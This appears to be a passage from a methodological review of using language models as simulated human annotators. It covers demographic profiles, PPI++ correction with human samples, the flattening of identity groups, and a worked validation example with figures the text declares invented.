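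On Brown and colleagues' scale, where 0.5 seems to mean no difference between groups, the results ranged from 0.46 to 0.55. The direction also changed with the dataset, as the models matched White raters more often on both POPQUORN tasks but less often on one of the toxicity datasets. Disagreement among people about a text predicted whether a model matched a rater far better than any demographic attribute did. Brown and colleagues conclude that models don't under-represent particular groups to a worrying degree, and that profiles could improve the match only slightly.

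This conclusion is too reassuring because they compared White raters with everyone else. In POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, Black raters scored comments higher than White raters did, while Hispanic raters scored them lower. A model's ratings could be much further from those of Black raters than from those of Hispanic raters, and comparing White raters with everyone else might hide most of that gap. A model can also match every group about equally often and still predict all of their ratings badly.

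### Correcting a model with a human sample

A model's errors matter less if a researcher measures them on a sample of human ratings and subtracts them. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, do this separately for each demographic group. They took 1,000 annotations from each POPQUORN rating task, pretended that all the human ratings were still unknown, and allowed themselves to reveal 200. Their method works as follows:

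1. The model rates all 1,000 items. Each item is a text paired with the person who rated it.
2. The researcher collects 100 human ratings at random.
3. A separate statistical model learns from these how the size of the language model's error depends on the rater's demographics.
4. The researcher collects the other 100 ratings in three batches, mostly from groups where the predicted error is large.
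5. Each human rating gets a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection, so that the extra ratings from some groups don't distort the result.
6. The researcher calculates a corrected average for each group, and repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data to get a confidence interval.

The correction uses an existing method called PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference. For each group, the formula is

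corrected average = H + λ × (M_rest − M_rated)

where H is the average of the human ratings collected, M_rated is the model's average on the same items, and M_rest is its average on the items without a human rating. Suppose people over 50 gave their emails an average of 3.4 for politeness, while the model gave those emails 3.0 and the remaining ones 2.9. With λ = 1, the corrected average is 3.4 + (2.9 − 3.0), or 3.3. The model's rating of 3.0 was 0.4 too low, but this error cancels out, and the formula only uses the model to judge how the remaining emails compare with the rated ones. With λ = 0, it ignores the model completely. PPI++ chooses λ from the data to make the result as precise as possible.

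The table shows the average error for GPT-5.2 over 20 trials. The errors are in percentage points, which apparently refer to the share of texts that a group considers polite or offensive.

| Method | Politeness, all ages | Politeness, over 50 | Offensiveness, all ages | Offensiveness, over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model only, no profile | 7.5 | 11.5 | 20.1 | 27.9 |
| Model only, ten rated examples | 7.5 | 16.3 | 14.2 | 24.5 |
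| Model only, profile | 7.0 | 12.9 | 19.7 | 28.4 |
| Corrected, human ratings chosen at random | 6.4 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Corrected, more ratings from groups with large errors | 7.1 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |

On offensiveness, the correction removed most of the error, while a profile made almost no difference. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true figure about 95% of the time with the correction, but only 13% of the time with the profile alone. On politeness, the model alone did nearly as well as the corrected estimates. Choosing more ratings from groups with large errors reduced the error for people over 50 but raised the average error across all ages. Mehrotra and colleagues recommend it only to researchers who care most about the groups that models get wrong.

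The table doesn't show how accurate the 200 human ratings would have been without a model. If every age group was close to the overall shares (44% polite, 32% offensive), a plain average of the randomly chosen ratings should be off by about 6.3 points on politeness and 4.7 on offensiveness. The corrected estimates are off by 6.4 and 3.9 points. By this rough calculation, most of the accuracy came from the human ratings, and the model added nothing on politeness and a little on offensiveness.

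A model can contribute more when its labels follow the human ratings more closely. With a large collection of texts and the best λ, the correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the model's labels and the human ratings. A correlation of 0.5 therefore has the same effect as collecting a third more human ratings, and a correlation of 0.8 the same effect as collecting nearly three times as many.

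The results for people over 50 are weak evidence about older people in general. Random sampling gave them only 9.2 of the 200 politeness ratings, which implies about 46 of the 1,000 annotations, roughly as many as one POPQUORN rater contributed. In the full dataset, people over 65 alone account for 14% of the politeness ratings that come with demographics, so the 1,000 annotations don't look like a random sample of it. This doesn't undermine the correction, which only has to recover the average of the data it is given.

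Mehrotra and colleagues also compared eight models without any correction. These are the average errors across demographic groups for six of them:

| Model | Politeness: no profile | Politeness: examples | Politeness: profile | Offensiveness: no profile | Offensiveness: examples | Offensiveness: profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 18.7 | 13.5 | 18.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 13.1 | 8.2 |
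| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 6.6 | 37.7 | 6.0 | 41.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.5 | 6.0 | 14.5 | 28.9 | 5.3 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7 | 7.7 | 6.3 | 9.4 | 5.0 | 14.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 67.3 | 34.1 | 68.7 |

On politeness, profiles reduced the error in four of the eight models and increased it in the other four. On offensiveness, they increased it in six. Ten rated examples usually helped much more than profiles on offensiveness, probably because they show the model how bad a comment must be before people call it offensive. People called 32% of the comments offensive, so Mistral's error of 67 points means it called nearly all of them offensive. A profile is unlikely to fix that, but a few rated examples or a sample of human ratings can.

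The extra effort in step 4 is only worthwhile if the model's errors differ between groups. In three further datasets, on irony, sarcasm and hate speech, none of 21 tests showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore recommend checking the first random batch before deciding how to collect the rest.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, favour this kind of statistical correction over treating simulated and human participants as interchangeable. They consider similar results in the past too weak a basis for treating them that way in studies meant to confirm a hypothesis. But they warn that corrections depend on conditions researchers have to justify, and that the gains may be modest when people's responses vary a lot, as they do in POPQUORN.

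### Are simulated groups too uniform?

A model can match people's average answer even when the answers of its simulated people vary too little. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) call this flattening in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They asked 3,200 people and four models from 2023, including GPT-4, open-ended questions about their lives, politics and other subjects, and collected 100 answers from each source for each of 16 identities. On nearly every measure, the models' answers varied less than people's. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 usually covered only three.

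GPT-4's answers also varied less than people's on the annotation questions, such as whether a message is toxic. This matters if, for example, a company uses simulated customers to estimate how many real customers would find an email extremely rude. If 5% would but the simulated customers all choose the middle of the scale, the company will conclude that nobody would. Raising the temperature did not solve the problem, because GPT-4's answers became incoherent before they were as varied as people's.

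Another objection is that models often describe a group the way outsiders imagine it. Asked to answer as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 responded to a question about immigration by mentioning that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border. On questions about life and politics, the answers models gave as members of a group were often closer to outsiders' imitations of the group than to what its members wrote. The annotation tasks showed no such effect because stating an identity hardly changed the answers.

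Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson expect both problems to persist in newer models, because training rewards the most likely text and online text rarely identifies its author. But they acknowledge that the harm is probably smaller for annotation than for questions about people's own lives, and may be acceptable when human labels would cost too much.

Amin and colleagues reply, in effect, that uniform answers help when the goal is an average, because they make a single estimate more reliable. That is right, but uniform answers don't help anyone who needs the spread of ratings. Amin and colleagues also concede that a model can converge on a wrong value, and they recommend regular checks against human ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that the uniformity may partly result from giving the model only a few attributes. A model trained on individuals' labels could reproduce differences within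 a group, and their results on texts with high disagreement support this, at least for people in the training data.

Neither reply addresses the moral part of the objection. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson point out that others have long spoken on behalf of disabled people and other marginalised groups, sometimes against those groups' wishes. Even a perfectly accurate simulation would exclude these groups from the discussion. Amin and colleagues agree that some decisions require the people affected to take part, however good the estimates are.

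If a researcher only wants variety, there is little reason to use demographic profiles. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compared them with personality types, star signs, political leanings and random descriptions of people, such as someone with a cat named George. Demographic profiles didn't produce a wider range of answers than the best alternative for any of the four models. Random descriptions usually produced the widest range, although one measure favoured them because the models repeated details such as the cat. The models wrote answers rather than giving ratings, and the answers didn't have to resemble anyone's real opinions. If labels have to show where people disagree, they need to vary on the texts people actually disagree about, and variety alone doesn't ensure that.

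### A worked example

Because results differ so much between tasks and models, researchers need to test each new combination of the two. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) recommends case-by-case validation, especially for subjective tasks, after finding that neither human nor model labels of evaluative language agreed well enough to train a classifier. The newest models in the studies above are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. We found no comparable test of the frontier models released in late 2026, so anyone who uses one as a simulated rater will have to test it themselves.

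Suppose a housing association has 6,000 emails to tenants and wants to know how tenants under 40 and those over 60 would rate the emails' politeness on a scale from 1 to 5. The figures in this example are invented. Before collecting any data, the association decides it can tolerate an error of up to 0.25 points in each group's average rating.

For the human pilot, the association picks 200 emails at random and splits them into two sets of 100. It recruits 120 tenants from each age group and assigns half of each group to each set. Every tenant rates 20 emails, so each email gets 12 ratings from each age group. The association needs two sets because it will try several prompts, and the best one on the first set may have done well partly by luck.

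A regression with offsets for both emails and raters shows that tenants over 60 rate the emails 0.30 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.43). Age explains only 1.5% of the variation, so it is nearly useless for predicting one tenant's rating, but the gap is large enough to matter for averages. If the interval had been narrow and close to zero, the association could have skipped age profiles.

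The association runs four prompts on the first set. One is unconditioned, one is a placebo that states a house number and a favourite colour, one states the tenant's age group, and one asks directly for the average rating that tenants of that age would give. Rerunning the unconditioned prompt changes its average by only 0.01 points, so random variation is not a concern here.

Tenants under 40 rated the first set at 3.10 on average, and tenants over 60 rated it at 3.40. The errors below are the model's average minus the tenants' average.

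| Prompt | Model, under 40 | Error | Model, over 60 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditioned | 2.80 | −0.30 | 2.80 | −0.60 |
| Placebo | 2.95 | −0.15 | 2.95 | −0.45 |
| Age profile | 3.00 | −0.10 | 3.05 | −0.35 |
| Direct question | 3.15 | +0.05 | 3.20 | −0.20 |

The age profile reduced the error for tenants over 60 by 0.25 points, but the placebo reduced it by 0.15, so stating the age accounts for only 0.10 points of the reduction. The model's ratings for the two groups also differ by only 0.05 points, with either the profile or the direct question, while the real gap is 0.30. Averaging the error over both groups would have hidden this discrepancy, and it can also hide a profile that helps one group while hurting another.

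The direct question did best, so the association tests it on the second set. The association follows a rule like the one in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026), which allows model estimates only after they pass an equivalence test on human data. The estimates pass if the whole 90% confidence interval for their error lies within the tolerance, here from −0.25 to +0.25. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because it can easily miss a large error in a small pilot.

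For tenants under 40, the error is +0.04, with an interval from −0.10 to +0.18, so the model passes. For tenants over 60, the error is −0.21, with an interval from −0.35 to −0.07, so the model fails, although the estimate itself is within the tolerance. Other tests compare a model with individual human raters. One of them, *AltRA-Test* (2026), is designed for raters who did not all label the same data.

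The association can now use the model's average for tenants under 40, but it needs to correct the model's average for tenants over 60. Tenants over 60 gave the second set of emails an average rating of 3.43, while the model's average for the same emails was 3.22. The model's average for the emails that nobody has rated is 3.25, so with λ = 1 the corrected average is 3.43 + (3.25 − 3.22) = 3.46. If the association can afford more human ratings, it should collect them from tenants over 60.

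A comparison of the two age groups should use corrected averages for both. An error of 0.25 points was acceptable for a single average, but it is almost as large as the gap between the groups.

The model could also pass the test but fail to find the emails most in need of rewriting, because errors on individual emails can cancel out in an average. To test for this, the association should check whether the emails in the second set that the model rates lowest are also the ones tenants rate lowest.
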